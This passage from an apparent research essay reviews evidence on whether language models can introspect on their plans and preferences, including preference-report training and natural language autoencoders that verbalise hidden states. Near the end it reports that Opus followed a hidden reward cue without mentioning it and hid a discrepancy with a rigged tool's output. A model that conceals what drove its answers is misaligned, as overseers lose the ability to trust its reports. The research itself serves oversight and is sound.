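A host could also contradict itself because it remembers its number but misreads the digits of a guess or scores it wrongly. The same objection applies more strongly to a second game by Huang and colleagues, in which the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of these games without contradicting itself. When the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still finished only 27.5%. Most of its contradictions must therefore have been caused by something other than not having an object in mind. The hangman test largely avoids this difficulty because its questions are directly about the word.

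A consistent game also doesn't prove that the host had a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never chooses a number. For each guess, it picks at random one of the numbers that still fit its earlier answers, and scores the guess as if that were the secret. It never contradicts itself, and its games last 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. The secret emerges only as the answers eliminate the alternatives. A player can't distinguish this improvisation from a choice made at the start unless the host commits to a number in advance, for example by publishing an encrypted fingerprint of it.

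### Claims to plan, or to write word by word

Models also make general claims about how they write. Some answers may describe choosing a theme and working towards it, and others may claim that a language model only predicts the next token. A model could have learned either description from text written by people.

Researchers do not appear to have compared such claims with internal measurements of planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* has the nearest result. Probes on the hidden states could predict a response's length, but the base models' own predictions had almost no correlation with the actual length. Most models with further training did only slightly better. This suggests that models can't automatically report information in their hidden states, although base models have had no training in answering questions about themselves.

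A model's general claim about whether it plans ahead would be hard to score, because the same model may plan in one task and improvise in another. The largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's study planned for "an" but hardly for rhymes, so it would be wrong if it said that it always plans ahead or that it never does. Researchers would have to ask about particular words in particular texts, including some the model planned and some it didn't, and see whether its answers differ accordingly.

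### Training models to report their preferences

Some reports do correspond to what drives a model's behaviour. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini new preferences and asked about them. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat. Each had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. If w(i) is the weight for attribute i and x(i) is an option's value on that attribute, scaled to make attributes comparable, the decision-maker chooses the option with the higher score:

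score = w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + w(5)x(5)

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never showed them the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make new choices and estimated from these how heavily the models weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider a choice and report only the weights they were using. The models made no choices in these conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from earlier answers.

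The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense can't explain these correlations, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

Next they trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether this training helped with 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to guess from what they already knew:

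| Preferences | Model | Correlation before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the choices | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Learned from the choices | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Already present in the model | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Already present in the model | GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation reported for people in similar tasks is about 0.80. They do not claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes. It could then give the right weights without inspecting how it makes its choices. The results for existing preferences rule this out, because the models had no such training on the new characters. But those preferences come from common knowledge, so another model might report them just as accurately.

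Even so, these reports are much better than Claude's explanation of its sum, and training improved them, possibly because it included correct reports. Ordinary training text contains no correct descriptions of how a particular model adds. Training a model this way to report planned words would be harder. Researchers can calculate preference weights from a model's choices, but they would have to find a plan inside the model before they knew the correct report.

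### Translating hidden states into text

A method that Anthropic published in May 2026 describes a model's hidden states in words without asking the model anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. If h is the original hidden state, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

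‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two. A description that leaves out something important will give a worse reconstruction, so the verbalizer learns to write informative ones. Nothing in the formula requires them to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which had read passages of text and guessed what a language model would need to represent at the end of each. This first stage let the reconstructor account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the hidden states, and the main training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

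The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. At the line break after "grab it", the descriptions mentioned a rabbit and suggested that the verse would end with that word. To test this, the researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into hidden states, and the researchers added the difference to Opus's hidden state at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". In one case it wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

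The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole hidden state with the reconstruction from the edited description, Opus's rhyme did not change. The same replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan, consistently produced "mouse". The researchers suggest that Opus may hold the plan at another layer or spread it over several tokens.

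I find this weaker evidence of planning than the original study of Haiku. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may have made that word more likely anywhere, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so Opus may have seen it in training and remembered how it ends.

Another of their experiments avoids the first problem. They asked Opus for a random odd number, but hidden instructions in the prompt revealed that even ones would earn a reward. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, and steered Opus with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction, although the edit did not name any number. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not recur with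 the public version of the model.

The method can also reveal a step that a model leaves out of its reply. In a test before its release, Opus had to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for the earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's output did.

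### False statements and the question of testimony

The descriptions contain many false statements. The descriptions for the couplet referred to lines that were not in the prompt, and one for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such statements against the text, and found that statements about general themes were more often true than statements about details. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Removing a true statement tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

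These checks work because anyone can compare a statement about the text with the text. A statement that Opus is planning to write "rabbit" needs a different check, such as steering or an attribution graph. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could add information that the hidden state doesn't contain. If the hidden state encoded only that a couplet about a carrot had just reached "grab it", the verbalizer could guess "rabbit" on its own. Jo's activation oracle, which answered questions about walking to a car wash, had the same weakness.

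The descriptions are also not Opus's own testimony, because the verbalizer writes them and nobody has asked Opus about its plan. The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus, but it was trained differently and receives one hidden state instead of the conversation. If it correctly describes a planned rhyme, this shows that an outside system can recover the plan, much as a successful probe does. Opus might still give a false account of how it wrote the line, or deny having planned it.

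Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this separation an advantage for finding out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. If they asked the model afterwards, it could reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed, or it could answer dishonestly. A verbalizer sees only one earlier hidden state, so it has less opportunity to add inferences from such clues, and it doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Its descriptions could therefore help researchers check what a model claims about its plans, provided that they also confirm the plan by intervening.
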